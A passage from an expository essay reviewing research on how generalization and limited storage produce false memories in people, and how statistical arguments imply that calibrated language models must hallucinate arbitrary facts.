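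De Araujo Sanchez and Zeithamova (2023) repeated the procedure closely and added a proper test of source memory. According to *Retrieval-based inference in the acquired equivalence paradigm* (2024), people were mostly aware that the untrained questions were new, and those who generalized more did not have more false memories. Even the people who generalized most took much longer to answer the untrained questions, which suggests they were working out the answers on the spot. But people in this study generalized only about 55% of the time, compared with 81% in Shohamy and Wagner's, and on the first round of questions they were not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. With so little generalization, any cost of generalizing would be hard to detect.

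The 2024 study investigated why the results differed so much. In it, 107 students each did one of two versions of the task. In one, each question always showed the same wrong scene beside the right one, while in the other the wrong scene kept changing, so students could also learn from which face and scene appeared together most often. This extra clue improved both learning and generalization, but the added generalization came from learning during the test. Neither group showed any sign of having stored the associations together beforehand.

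### Do people who generalize well make more errors?

If false memories are an unavoidable result of generalizing, people who generalize well might be expected to have more of them. Warner and colleagues predicted this and tested it in their 2026 preprint, using four tasks to measure generalization and four to measure memory specificity. For generalization, participants did an associative inference task and an acquired equivalence task, sorted blended faces into families, and sorted cartoon animals into two categories. For memory specificity, they had to say when they had encountered particular combinations, recognize faces they had studied, tell studied pictures from similar ones (one cat from another, for example), and remember the exact colours of objects. Participants also studied five lists of ten related words and recalled each list after two and a half minutes of arithmetic.

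The 202 participants falsely recalled the missing word for 43% of the lists. Better generalizers did so slightly less often, the opposite of what Warner and colleagues had expected (*r* = −0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). People with better memory for details also had fewer false recalls (*r* = −0.22). Because the two skills were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.66), Warner and colleagues tested how well each predicted false recall with the other held constant. Better memory for details still predicted fewer false recalls, but generalization made almost no difference.

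Even with specificity held constant, people who generalized better recalled more of the words that were on the lists. Warner and colleagues suggest that these people were more likely to notice a list's theme, which helped them remember its words. This tendency apparently improved true recall without adding to false recall.

The correlation of −0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the differences in false recall between people. Five lists are also too few to measure each person's tendency to falsely recall words precisely, and the measure's reliability was only 0.47 out of a possible 1. Imprecise measurement makes correlations look weaker than they are, but correcting for this alone would change −0.15 to about −0.22, which is further from the positive correlation that was predicted. With 202 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to −0.01, so a substantial positive correlation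 is unlikely.

The estimate for generalization with specificity held constant is less certain because the two skills overlap so much. People who remember that the truck went with both the man and the boy can use those two memories to make the inference. Any test of generalization is therefore partly a test of memory for particular events, which makes the effects of the two skills hard to separate statistically. It is safer to conclude that people can be good at both than that generalization itself has no effect.

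According to Warner and colleagues, an earlier study by Varga, Gaugler and Talarico (2019) had mixed results. Its first experiment found no relationship between people's ability to infer new facts and their false recognition of missing words. Another experiment, which presented new inferences as a good thing rather than as false memories, found some evidence of one. *Healthy Middle-Aged Adults Have Preserved Mnemonic Discrimination and Integration* tested another prediction of a trade-off, that middle-aged people would be better than young people at linking related pairs but worse at telling similar memories apart. The two age groups performed similarly on both.

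Other comparisons between people support the trade-off. Warner and colleagues cite studies in which people who think more creatively had more false memories. They also cite the patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, who had trouble with inference and falsely recalled fewer words. However, the patients are a poor guide to differences among healthy people, because damage may disrupt a process that all healthy people have. One healthy person may infer better than another simply because she remembers more.

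### A cost to each inference, but not to being good at it

Carpenter and Schacter asked whether a person is more likely to misremember two events after linking them, while Warner and colleagues asked whether people who are better at linking events misremember more than other people do. The first can be true even if the second is false, so the two sets of results are compatible, though they look inconsistent. For example, most people make more mistakes when they type faster than usual, but skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners.

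Suppose that before making any inferences, Ann misplaces 15% of background details and Ben misplaces 25%. Each successful inference adds six percentage points to the error rate for the scenes involved, about what Carpenter and Schacter found. If Ann succeeds at 90% of the inferences, her error rate becomes 15 + 0.9 × 6 = 20.4%. If Ben succeeds at half, his becomes 25 + 0.5 × 6 = 28%. Inference raised Ann's error rate by 5.4 points and Ben's by only 3, but Ann still makes fewer errors because her memory was better to begin with. Someone who compared only their final scores would conclude that inference does no harm, or even that it helps.

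Carpenter and Schacter's design avoids this problem by comparing each person with herself. But it only works with people who get some inferences wrong, so it has to leave out those who infer best. The analysis of Experiment 1 excluded two people who got every inference right, and the 2018 study excluded three young adults who got more than 91% right. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the people who infer best also mix up the couches after linking the man to the boy.

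Warner and colleagues included such people, but they counted false recalls of words such as "sweet", not details that people moved between events they had linked. They allow that connecting separate events on demand may create false memories through a different process from the one behind stable differences in false recall. A study could test this by asking the couch questions of a sample as large as theirs, with enough difficult inferences that even the best participants sometimes fail. It could then estimate how much each person's error rate rises after a successful inference, and whether the rise is smaller in people who remember details well.

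The existing results suggest that the processes that support inference cause a modest increase in memory errors. In Warner and colleagues' study, the best generalizers did not have many more false recalls than the others, which suggests that good inference does not always require a large loss of accuracy, unless something else about their memories made up for it. Carpenter and Schacter's participants linked people correctly in most of the sets. When they did, they put the wrong detail in a scene on only about a quarter of the questions, slightly more often than if they had made no inference.

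## Checking a memory before reporting it

If producing a candidate memory and accepting it are separate steps, a later check could catch errors such as "sweet" and leave useful inference intact. One such check is source monitoring, for which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out the standard framework in *Source Monitoring*. On their account, memories don't come with labels recording their origin, so people have to infer it from what a memory is like. A memory of seeing something usually has more colour and sound in it than a memory of imagining it. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives the everyday example of deciding whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it. Failures range from the trivial, such as telling a joke to the person you heard it from, to the grave, such as mistaking a dream of abuse for a childhood memory.

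### A mother and her thirty-year-old baby

Some patients with brain damage seem to have lost a check of this kind. In the late nineteenth century the Russian physician Sergei Korsakoff observed that many alcoholic patients with amnesia gave detailed accounts of events that had never happened. Doctors now often see the same thing in patients after an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall) bursts on the anterior communicating artery, at the front of the brain.

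The neurologist Armin Schnider described one such patient in *Spontaneous Confabulation and the Adaptation of Thought to Ongoing Reality* (2003). She was 58 and in hospital after her aneurysm ruptured, but she was convinced that she was at home and had to feed her baby, who was in fact over 30. Her memory of having a baby to feed was presumably real and had once been a good guide to what to do next. Her mistake was to treat it as true now. Evidence rarely changes such a patient's mind, and Schnider notes that it is easier to convince the mother that her baby has already eaten than that the baby has grown up. Another patient, who was in Berne but believed he was in Bordeaux, agreed that the view from his window did not look like Bordeaux but still believed he was there.

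Schnider calls these confabulations "spontaneous". Patients produce them without being asked, believe them, and sometimes act on them. "Provoked" confabulations are responses to questions or memory tests, such as extra words that someone adds when trying to recall a list. Healthy people also produce provoked confabulations if an experimenter presses them for details of something they remember poorly. Schnider and his colleagues found that some patients had many spontaneous confabulations and few provoked ones, while others with similarly severe memory problems had the reverse.

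Provoked confabulation gives some support to the idea that confabulation is a side effect of a useful ability. Patients who produced more provoked confabulations also tended to recall more of the correct words and do better on a test of verbal fluency, and Schnider describes these errors as a trade-off for remembering more. He found no such link for spontaneous confabulation.

Patients who confabulate are no more likely than other amnesic patients to invent answers to questions about things that don't exist, such as "Where is Premola?" or "Who is Princess Lolita?" *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* adds that they also answer "I don't know" when asked what they did on 13 March 1985. This is evidence against an old theory that they confabulate to fill gaps in their memory and avoid embarrassment. Their false statements are mostly made of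 real memories, and they are not especially prone to unsupported guesses like the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave.

### Old pictures in a new run

Schnider and his colleagues designed a task to find out why old memories seem current to these patients. In the first run, a patient looks at a long series of pictures, some of which appear more than once, and is supposed to say "yes" to every repeat. Anything familiar must be a repeat, so this run measures how well the patient can learn and recognize pictures.

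An hour later the patient sees the same pictures in a different order. The instructions are to forget the first run and say "yes" only to pictures that repeat within the second. When a picture of a kettle first appears in this run, the patient may well recognize it from an hour ago, but the right answer is "no".

On the first run, most of the spontaneous confabulators did badly, and so did most of the amnesic patients who did not confabulate. On the second run, the other amnesic patients and the healthy participants did about as well as before. Every spontaneous confabulator had a larger increase in wrong "yes" answers than anyone in those two groups.

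This result had two possible explanations. New pictures might make such a weak impression on confabulating patients that older memories dominate, or the patients might fail to suppress old memories that come to mind. To decide between them, the researchers used four runs, with breaks of one, five and thirty minutes. If new pictures made an unusually weak impression, the confabulating patients should have missed more of the real repeats than the other amnesic patients. Both groups missed many, with no difference between them. Only the confabulating patients gave sharply more wrong "yes" answers from run to run, even after the half-hour break.

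The other amnesic patients might have avoided this error only because they had forgotten the earlier runs. Forgetting can't explain why the healthy participants also made few errors, because they remembered the pictures best. They rejected a kettle from the first run even though it was familiar.

Schnider concludes that the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eyes, normally suppresses memories that have nothing to do with the present. His confabulating patients had damage in the rear of this region or in areas directly connected to it. Seven of the eight patients his team followed stopped confabulating, and their recovery coincided with normal performance on the second run. Scores on other tests of memory and planning did not track recovery as reliably.

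The check appears to be fast. Schnider reported in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2013) that 200 to 300 milliseconds after healthy people saw a picture they knew only from the first run, their brain activity differed from the response to other pictures. Signs of recognition came later, at 400 to 600 milliseconds. If the brain sorts memories before people are aware of their content, that would explain why the patients are so sure of themselves. Such a check would also differ from stopping to ask whether one really heard "sweet".

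### Suppression or strategic retrieval

The psychologists Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa argue instead that confabulating patients are bad at strategic retrieval, which remembering often requires. Strategic retrieval means directing a search through memory and then judging whether the result is plausible and answers the question. On their account, the mother fails to test the idea of a hungry baby against other things she knows, such as her own age. On Schnider's account, her brain never marks the memory as out of date, so she has no reason to test it.

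Schnider's main evidence against the strategic account is that his spontaneous confabulators did no worse than equally amnesic patients on tests of planning and self-control. But Gilboa and his colleagues found confabulating patients who failed both Schnider's task and another that required telling very similar items apart. Schnider replies that the two tasks produce different electrical responses in the brain, though he allows that both processes may contribute in some patients. He also acknowledges that his task may predict confabulation poorly when researchers select patients by the cause of their brain damage instead of matching them for severity of amnesia.

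His theory covers only some cases. Many patients confabulate in conversation without acting on what they say, and relatively few of them fail his task. One of his own patients, who confabulated very severely, merged events from over 25 years into a single episode. Poor judgement of what a memory search retrieves seems to explain that more naturally than a confusion of past with present.

Both theories attribute confabulation at least partly to a failure that occurs after a memory has come to mind. Schnider's theory separates retrieving a memory from checking it more cleanly, because in the other theory a strategic search can also fail by never finding the right memory. This separation may help explain why damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reduced false recall in the word-list studies, even though McCormick and colleagues report that confabulation is associated mainly with damage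 to the rearmost part of that region. Perhaps such damage can make a list's theme less likely to bring to mind a word that wasn't on it and also weaken the check on memories of one's own life.

### Warnings before the list

Studies of healthy people can test this more directly, because experimenters can change how participants check their memories. The simplest way is to warn them. According to *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, experimenters usually explain that the words on each list are related, that the test will include related words that were not on the list, and that participants should avoid recalling or recognizing these.

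*Remembering words not presented in lists* (Gallo, Roberts and Seamon, 1997) compared students who received such a warning with students who were only urged to avoid false alarms and students who did not know about the effect. The warned students falsely recognized fewer of the missing words than either other group, but still recognized many. *Attempting to avoid illusory memories* (McDermott and Roediger, 1998) also found that false recognition persisted despite explicit warnings, even on an immediate test.

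Some of the benefit may come from general caution. In *Strategic Processes In False Recognition Memory* (2004), warned participants became more reluctant to call any word "old", but the warning did not reduce their extra tendency to call the missing words "old". A warning given before the list can also affect more than checking, because people who know the trick can look out for the missing word while they listen.

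### Pictures instead of printed words

Pictures reduce the error much more clearly. Israel and Schacter (1997), in *Pictorial encoding reduces false recognition of semantic associates*, had students study fourteen lists of twelve related words. Everyone heard each word, and one group also saw it in print while the other saw a line drawing of what it named. Each of these groups had 12 students in the first experiment and 18 in the second.

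| Share of words called "old" | Experiment 1: print | Experiment 1: pictures | Experiment 2: print | Experiment 2: pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words they studied | 73% | 76% | 79% | 78% |
| Missing words from lists they studied | 47% | 17% | 66% | 35% |
| Missing words from lists they did not study | 27% | 4% | 28% | 8% |

False recognition fell by about 30 percentage points in both experiments, and correct recognition hardly changed. Israel and Schacter suggest that students who had studied pictures expected to remember a picture for every word on the lists, so when a word brought no picture to mind, they took this as a sign that it was new. Schacter, Israel and Racine (1999), in *Suppressing False Recognition in Younger and Older Adults*, named this rule the "distinctiveness heuristic" and found that pictures also help older adults, who are more prone to false recognition.

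The theme still influenced students who had seen the pictures. These students accepted far fewer missing words even from lists they had never studied. After subtracting those responses, false recognition fell only from 20% to 13% in the first experiment and from 38% to 27% in the second, and neither fall was statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from rejecting new words of every kind.

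Researchers disagree about whether the benefit arises at the test. *Effects of distinctive encoding on correct and false memory* sets out the rival explanation that attending to distinctive details weakens the links between the words, making the missing word less likely to come to mind. Smith and Hunt (2019), in *When do pictures reduce false memory?*, point out that people do not consistently name Israel and Schacter's drawings with the intended words. A drawing that suggests some other word might well make the theme of its list less clear.

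Weaker links can't be the whole explanation, because they would not make students better at rejecting words from lists they had never studied. The test also mattered. Half of the test words came with a drawing and half were only spoken. In the first experiment, students who had studied pictures accepted 25% of the missing words when they only heard them and 9% when they also saw a drawing. Their correct recognition rose from 69% to 84%. The same students had the same memories of the lists in both cases, so the difference must have arisen at the test, where an unfamiliar drawing gave them a good reason to say "new". In the second experiment, acceptance of the missing words also fell, from 41% to 30%, but the drop was not significantly larger than in the group that had studied print.

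### What a stricter check costs

Only some of people's memory errors come from the processes that support inference. The mother in Schnider's hospital confabulated because her brain failed to rule out an old memory, not because she generalized too far. Inference does contribute to the errors with the word lists, because grasping the theme makes the missing word tempting. But how often people report that word also depends on how well they check it, and better checking can reduce errors without making the theme less clear. Some confabulation is therefore a failure of checking, and even some that comes from generalization is avoidable.

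A defender of the premise can reply that a standard strict enough to reject false memories will reject true ones too. We can roughly estimate this loss from Israel and Schacter's figures. Their students also reported whether they remembered encountering each word they called "old" or just knew it had been there. For the students who had studied print, accepting only the remembered words would have cut false recognition from 47% to 30% in the first experiment and from 66% to 47% in the second. Correct recognition would have fallen from 73% to 54% and from 79% to 62%, a loss of about one true memory for each error avoided.

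The reply is right about strictness alone. But the students who had studied pictures did better on both counts without this extra standard, with 76% correct and 17% false in the first experiment. Israel and Schacter found that the picture group set a stricter standard than the print group and was also better at telling studied words from new ones. These students could be strict and still recognize studied words because they had something to check against, which requires storing details of each word as well as the theme.

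## Why a limited memory should distort

Detailed memories, like those of the students who had studied pictures, fade and take up storage space. If no memory can keep every detail, limited storage may lead to some confabulation in both people and machines. This is the second premise of the argument that confabulation is unavoidable. Theories of how a limited memory would work if it were as accurate as possible support it.

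### The best guess from a blurred memory

In experiments published in 1991, Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan had people report the location of a dot in a circle. People mentally divided the circle into quadrants, though no one had told them to, and placed the dots too close to a central point in each quadrant. In the researchers' explanation, called the category adjustment model, people have an inexact memory of the dot and also know where dots in that quadrant tend to be. Someone who has to name an exact location will be closest on average if she picks a point between the remembered location and the typical one.

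The formula, which Xu, Hemmer and Zhang (2024), in *Towards a Generalized Bayesian Model of Reconstructive Memory*, set out in an equivalent form, is a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × trace + (1 − *w*) × category average

The weight *w* is the category's variance divided by the sum of the category's and the trace's variances. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The blurrier the trace, the more the estimate depends on the category.

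Suppose noon temperatures in a town in March average 5°C, with a variance of 9. A resident's memory of any one day's temperature is right on average, but its errors have a variance of 16. Her best estimate gives her memory a weight of 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36 and the March average the remaining 0.64. If she remembers 10°C, that estimate is 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 5 = 6.8°C.

If she always reported the temperature she remembered, her mean squared error would be 16. If she ignored her memory and said "5" every time, it would be 9. The weighted average reduces it to 5.76, which is better than either source alone.

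How much she gains depends on the day's temperature. When it was 5 degrees, her mean squared error is only about 2. When it was 13 degrees, she recalls about 8 on average, and her mean squared error is about 28, much worse than if she had trusted her memory. Trusting her memory does better on any day more than 5.8 degrees from the average, or about one day in twenty. So even the most accurate possible policy gets unusual cases systematically wrong.

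People do not follow this formula exactly. Under the formula, the pull towards the average keeps growing as cases become more unusual, so the resident would recall a freak March day of 25 degrees as about 12. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Tompary and Thompson-Schill in which people learned where pictures of birds and other things were on a screen. They later placed typical birds too close to the centre of the bird group but placed atypical birds, such as a penguin, more accurately. *Object Feature Memory Is Distorted by Category Structure* (2024) reports that features unique to one object were similarly protected from distortion, in categories that people had only just learned.

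Xu and colleagues explain this by adding a step in which people judge whether the item belongs to the category. If the resident decides that the 25-degree day was not an ordinary March day, she has little idea what temperature to expect and relies on her memory. If the variance of temperatures on such days were 400 instead of 9, the weight on the trace would rise to 0.96 and she would recall about 24 degrees. Distortion should then be worst for cases that are unusual but not unusual enough to stand out.

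*Central tendency biases must be accounted for* (2021) describes an unresolved debate over whether people's answers are pulled towards the average of a category or just towards what they saw recently.

### An error in the report

Many people wrongly think that San Diego is west of Reno, presumably because most of California is west of Nevada. Sampaio (2006), in *Representations in Memory for Spatial Location*, uses this example to ask whether such errors are in the memory itself or only in what people report. In Sampaio's experiments, people who had just put a target in the wrong place could still pick out the right place soon after. The category had affected where they put the target, but they had not lost the original memory.

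Holden, Newcombe and Shipley (2015), in *Categorical Biases in Spatial Memory*, found the same with detailed pictures. People choosing a point's location from four options chose the correct one over options closer to the middle of the region. When they made mistakes, they tended to choose a location shifted towards the middle. In a second experiment, people who were uncertain chose these shifted locations more often than the correct one. *Categorical judgments do not modify sensory representations in working memory* (2021) likewise concludes that categorizing something leaves the short-term memory of it intact.

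Sampaio and Wang (2018) discuss another explanation in which the memory is undistorted. People may reject any remembered location that falls outside the quadrant. This removes only outward errors, so on average their answers for dots near a boundary shift inward. If either explanation is right, the distortion can arise when people answer, and a different question can bring out a more accurate memory.

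### Remembering with less storage

The category adjustment model starts from a memory trace that is already blurred. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, is about what to store in the first place when there isn't room for everything. The "rate" is the number of bits stored per item, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The "distortion" is the average error in reconstructing the items from what was stored. For each rate, there is a minimum distortion that no storage method can beat.

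If the resident can measure the temperature exactly but can keep only one bit per day, her best choice is to record whether the day was warmer than average. If the temperatures follow a bell curve, she should later reconstruct every warm day as 7.4 degrees and every cold day as 2.6. Her mean squared error is then 3.3, compared with 9 if she stored nothing. A second bit per day could reduce it to 1.1. As storage increases, her reconstructions shift from typical warm and cold days to values closer to the actual temperatures.

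Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, applied the theory to human memory. They suggest that people compress experiences with a generative model, which describes how hidden factors produce what we observe. For example, the topic of a text makes some words more likely than others, so someone who knows these patterns can store the topic and later generate words that fit it. This compression first discards details that are unimportant under the model.

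To simulate this, Nagy and colleagues used variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress each input into a small set of numbers and then reconstruct the input from them. Training minimizes *D* + β*R*, where *D* is the distortion, *R* is the rate and β sets the penalty for storage, so a higher β means stronger compression.

Their chess simulation shows how useful such compression can be. To represent players of different skill, they trained networks on between 0.1% and 90% of about 250,000 positions from real games. Training on more positions made the networks much better at reconstructing real positions, but helped much less when the pieces were shuffled. People show a similar pattern. After seeing a real position for a few seconds, amateurs can put back about five pieces and grandmasters nearly all of them, but the grandmasters' advantage shrinks when the pieces are shuffled. Knowing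 the regularities of chess therefore makes memory for ordinary positions more accurate.

Nagy and colleagues also trained a network on excerpts from Wikipedia and gave it word lists like those that make people recall "sleep". It reconstructed these lists better than lists of random words, but it also produced the missing words about as often as the studied ones. (Its associations were not always human. In Wikipedia, "chair" is strongly related to "organization".)

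As Nagy and colleagues increased the compression, the network reproduced fewer of the studied words. It rarely produced the missing words at first, then did so more often, then rarely again once it had lost even the theme. Human memory changes in a similar way over time. In one experiment they cite, people recalled far fewer of the studied words after three weeks, but their recall of the missing words had hardly changed. In another, people recalled almost none of the missing words after two months.

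The theory doesn't specify how much compression corresponds to a delay of three weeks, and Nagy and colleagues chose the starting level to match people's performance immediately after hearing a list. The rise and fall is therefore better evidence for the theory than the match at the start. *A compressed code for memory discrimination* (2025) gives some independent support by linking heavier compression of pictures to more false recognition of similar ones.

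When Nagy and colleagues gave the simulation more storage by reducing the compression below the level that matched human performance, the false memories gradually disappeared. With enough storage, the theory allows word-for-word recall. The errors came from the shortage of storage, and a network could know the regularities without making them.

### Numbers that fit the rule

If people fill gaps in memory by generalizing, the way they generalize should predict their memory errors. DeStefano, Brady and Vul (*A Framework for Predicting Memory Errors*, 2021) tested this with numbers, because two numbers can belong together without being close in value. Someone who sees 10, 20, 30 and 40 may expect 80 to belong with them but not 23, even though 23 is much closer to the numbers she saw.

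A Bayesian account of generalization explains why by weighting each possible rule by how likely it was to produce the examples. A new number seems to belong if rules with high weights include it. There are ten multiples of ten from 10 to 100, but 31 whole numbers from 10 to 40. If each example is an independent random draw, four particular multiples of ten up to 40 are 3.1⁴, or about 92, times as likely under the rule "multiples of ten" as under "numbers from 10 to 40".

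In the first experiment, 171 people saw sets of four numbers and added others that they thought belonged. Some of the 60 sets came from a range, some from a simple rule, and others from rules that are hard to put into words, such as leaving a remainder of 6 when divided by 8. In the second experiment, 91 other people saw the same sets for 150 milliseconds each. Two seconds later, they chose which of three numbers had been in the set. One was correct, one was the number that people in the first experiment had added most often, and one was a number they had rarely added.

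People chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. When they were wrong, they chose the popular addition significantly more often than the rare one. This held even when the rare addition was the more popular of the two for other sets, so the result did not depend on some numbers being popular in general. The size of the effect did not differ significantly between the types of set.

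This is good evidence that generalization influences which wrong number people choose, but much weaker evidence that it causes them to choose a wrong one. DeStefano and colleagues deliberately flashed the sets so briefly that people would make errors, and nobody could answer "I don't know". Someone who had missed part of a set had to guess, and a number that fitted the rest was a sensible guess.

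### A second store for exact memories

The brain may not have to fit everything into one compressed store. In 1995, McClelland and colleagues proposed that people have two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus quickly records individual events, while the neocortex slowly learns what events have in common. A single network that learned each new event quickly would tend to overwrite what it had already learned. If the hippocampus replays its records many times, the neocortex can learn from them gradually instead.

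*Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) simulates the neocortex and hippocampus as two networks that learn from a third. The third network, the "teacher", produces examples that follow a fixed rule, usually with some random noise. The "student", which represents the neocortex, adjusts its connections to learn the rule. The "notebook", which represents the hippocampus, records each example after one exposure and replays it to the student.

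The notebook could recall the examples accurately from the beginning but predicted new ones poorly. For the student, the effect of replaying the examples depended on how noisy they were. Without noise, replay improved both its memory of the examples and its predictions for new ones. With moderate noise, its predictions improved at first and then got worse, because it had begun to learn the noise along with the rule. When the examples were almost all noise, any replay could make its predictions worse.

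So a student working alone does face a tradeoff, because fitting every noisy example exactly makes it learn the rule less well. Sun and colleagues avoided the tradeoff by stopping the replay when further learning would worsen the student's predictions. The student then predicted new examples nearly as well as possible but remembered the old ones imperfectly, while the notebook still held accurate copies of them.

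Sun and colleagues propose that the brain also regulates what the neocortex learns. A girl who spends a day at a lake with her father might learn that fresh strawberries taste sweet. Her father's shirt matched the strawberries only by coincidence, so that detail should stay in her hippocampus as part of her memory of the day. Researchers don't yet know whether the brain does this, because they can't measure how predictable most real experiences are. But the simulation shows that a system can learn general rules without distorting its record of particular cases.

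The two stores can also work together in a way that does distort memories. In *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, Spens and Burgess (2024) had a network representing the hippocampus memorize 10,000 images and replay them to a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder could then reconstruct images from fragments, generate new ones, and solve simple analogies, such as applying the change from a cylinder to a sphere to a different scene. The process that let it generate new images also caused errors in the ones it reconstructed. Handwritten digits became more typical, so two different 4s looked more alike than the originals did.

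In a fuller version of the model, the hippocampus stores a summary of each event along with the details the autoencoder predicts badly. This version also recalled words that were not on the word lists, and did so more often when the lists were longer, as people do. Storing more of the poorly predicted details made its reconstructions of images more accurate but took up more space. Spens and Burgess justify the summaries by the limited capacity of the hippocampus, but they did not simulate that limit. Their results show what errors a brain would make if it saved space this way, but they do not establish how much space it needs to save.

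In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, Spens and Burgess (2026) extended the model to stories, with a language model in place of the neocortex. For one story, about a girl's trip to an aquarium, the system stored a summary and one surprising detail, that she napped on the way. Its reconstruction added that her favourite part was the shark tank, which was not in the original. Across 500 stories, Spens and Burgess compared this method with storing only the summary, the whole text or nothing, and found a trade-off between the size of the record and the accuracy of recall.

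They then trained the language model on its own reconstructions, to represent the neocortex gradually taking over a memory. "The War of the Ghosts", the story that Bartlett's readers had distorted, changed more after this training than it had from compression alone. In another test, they trained each copy of the model on Wikipedia articles about a different subject before it learned the story. The copy trained on health added a doctor who bandaged a man's wound, and the copy trained on sport described the men playing football.

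### Scarce storage and forced answers

These theories support the second premise only where storage is scarce and someone must give a single exact answer. Under those conditions, they give good reasons to expect distortion. An exact record of an event removes the need to reconstruct it. Nobody can keep exact records of everything, and in Sun and colleagues' simulation the accuracy of the notebook depended on its size. But a limited store can still hold exact records of whatever matters most or is hardest to reconstruct.

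The resident could also report a margin of error, which would make her calibrated overall but wouldn't remove the distortion. When she remembers 10 degrees, there is a 95% chance, given what she knows, that the temperature was between 2.1 and 11.5 degrees, so she could honestly say "about 7, give or take 5" instead of "6.8". Over many days, 95% of such ranges would contain the true temperature. They would still be misleading about unusual days. When the temperature had really been 13 degrees, only about 39% of them would include it.

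Rate-distortion theory proves that a memory with too little storage must lose information, but not that it must replace what it loses with falsehoods. A gap in someone's recollection also counts as distortion, because it differs from the original. Filling the gap with whatever usually happens is the best policy if a person is judged on how close her whole account comes to the truth and gets no credit for marking the parts she is unsure of. Someone who remembers the aquarium and the nap could instead say that she has forgotten which tank the girl liked. Spens and Burgess's later model stores surprising details separately from the summary, so a further step could in principle label everything else as a reconstruction.

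How the theory scores errors matters even more for arbitrary facts. Suppose someone had to guess strangers' birthdays and were penalized by the square of the number of days she was off by. Her best strategy would be to guess a date around the start of July for everyone, and she would be wrong nearly every time. Averaging doesn't help here because a near miss on a birthday is useless for most purposes.

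Repetition makes some arbitrary facts much easier to learn. Sun and colleagues point out that a fact can be arbitrary and still perfectly predictable. Nothing else about France implies that its capital is Paris, but reliable sources always agree on it, so even a slow learner that keeps only regularities can learn it. Such a learner has no regularity to find in a birthday that someone mentions once.

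## Arbitrary facts and the limits of training data

A language model reads many people's birthdays only once and most people's never. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that this is enough to make some models state falsehoods, even if everything they read was true and they can store all of it. The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

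### Estimating what the data left out

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 160 notes each correctly give the birthday of one resident picked at random. On average, about 20 residents never come up, so there is about a 20% chance that the next note will be about someone new. A reader who has only the notes and doesn't know the town's population can still estimate this chance. She divides the number of residents who come up exactly once (about 32) by the number of notes (160), which gives 20%.

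The share of notes about people who come up exactly once is a good guide to how often the next note will be about someone new. If you take one of these notes out of the pile, none of the others mention the same person, so that person would have been new to someone who had read all the other notes. Statisticians call this share the Good–Turing estimate. It works however unevenly the notes are spread among the residents, and its likely error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* notes.

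Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a roughly constant share of items appears only once, however large the collection grows. Notes of public meetings, for example, contain plenty of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. Developers also reduce repetition by removing duplicate texts before training.

### From missing facts to false statements

Suppose a model has read the 160 notes, memorized the 80 birthdays in them, and now writes notes of its own. It also has a list of all the residents' names. If it is calibrated, it will write about the other 20 residents as often as real notes do, which is 20% of the time. Nothing it has read indicates their birthdays, so it has to guess, and it will guess wrong 364 times out of 365. About 20% of its notes will therefore be false.

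Here "calibrated" means that the model's probabilities match how often people write each statement, rather than how often it turns out to be true. Kalai and Vempala proved that for at least 99% of training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents, *n*. Miscalibration is the share of the model's probability that would have to be moved to make the model calibrated. The last term is negligible for today's huge training sets.

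The third term is tiny when there are vastly more ways to be wrong than right. Kalai and Vempala's example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because of its good reviews. Almost any such post that a model made up would be false. If half of these posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it writes. The same model could still be very useful in a phone keyboard, suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna", because the person typing knows what she ate.

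For birthdays, however, this version of the bound is useless, a problem that a later theorem fixes. There are only 364 false dates for each true one, so the third term is 300/364, or about 0.82, and the bound is below zero unless nearly every birthday appears only once in the training data.

Kalai and Vempala also assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the training data contain no falsehoods, and that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others to be true. They consider the last assumption the most important. That assumption fails if many people eat the same lunch every day, because a model can then generalize from their habits and correctly state what they ate on a day it never read about, instead of hallucinating.

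The lower bound on the hallucination rate can't be raised much, because Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate. The model memorizes every fact in the training data, including those that appear only once, and spreads its remaining probability evenly over everything else. The hallucinations in the proof are therefore about facts missing from the training data, and the facts that appear once serve only to estimate how many are missing.

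### Recognizing true statements and producing them

Kalai and colleagues later proved a more general result by comparing two tasks, writing valid statements and recognizing them. They divide all the plausible statements of some kind into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. In the town, *V* contains 100 true birthdays and *E* contains 36,400 false ones.

Next, they construct a test called "Is it valid?". Half of the test statements come from real text and are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for any model,

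err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- err is the share of the model's own statements that are errors.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the rule labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid statements and errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

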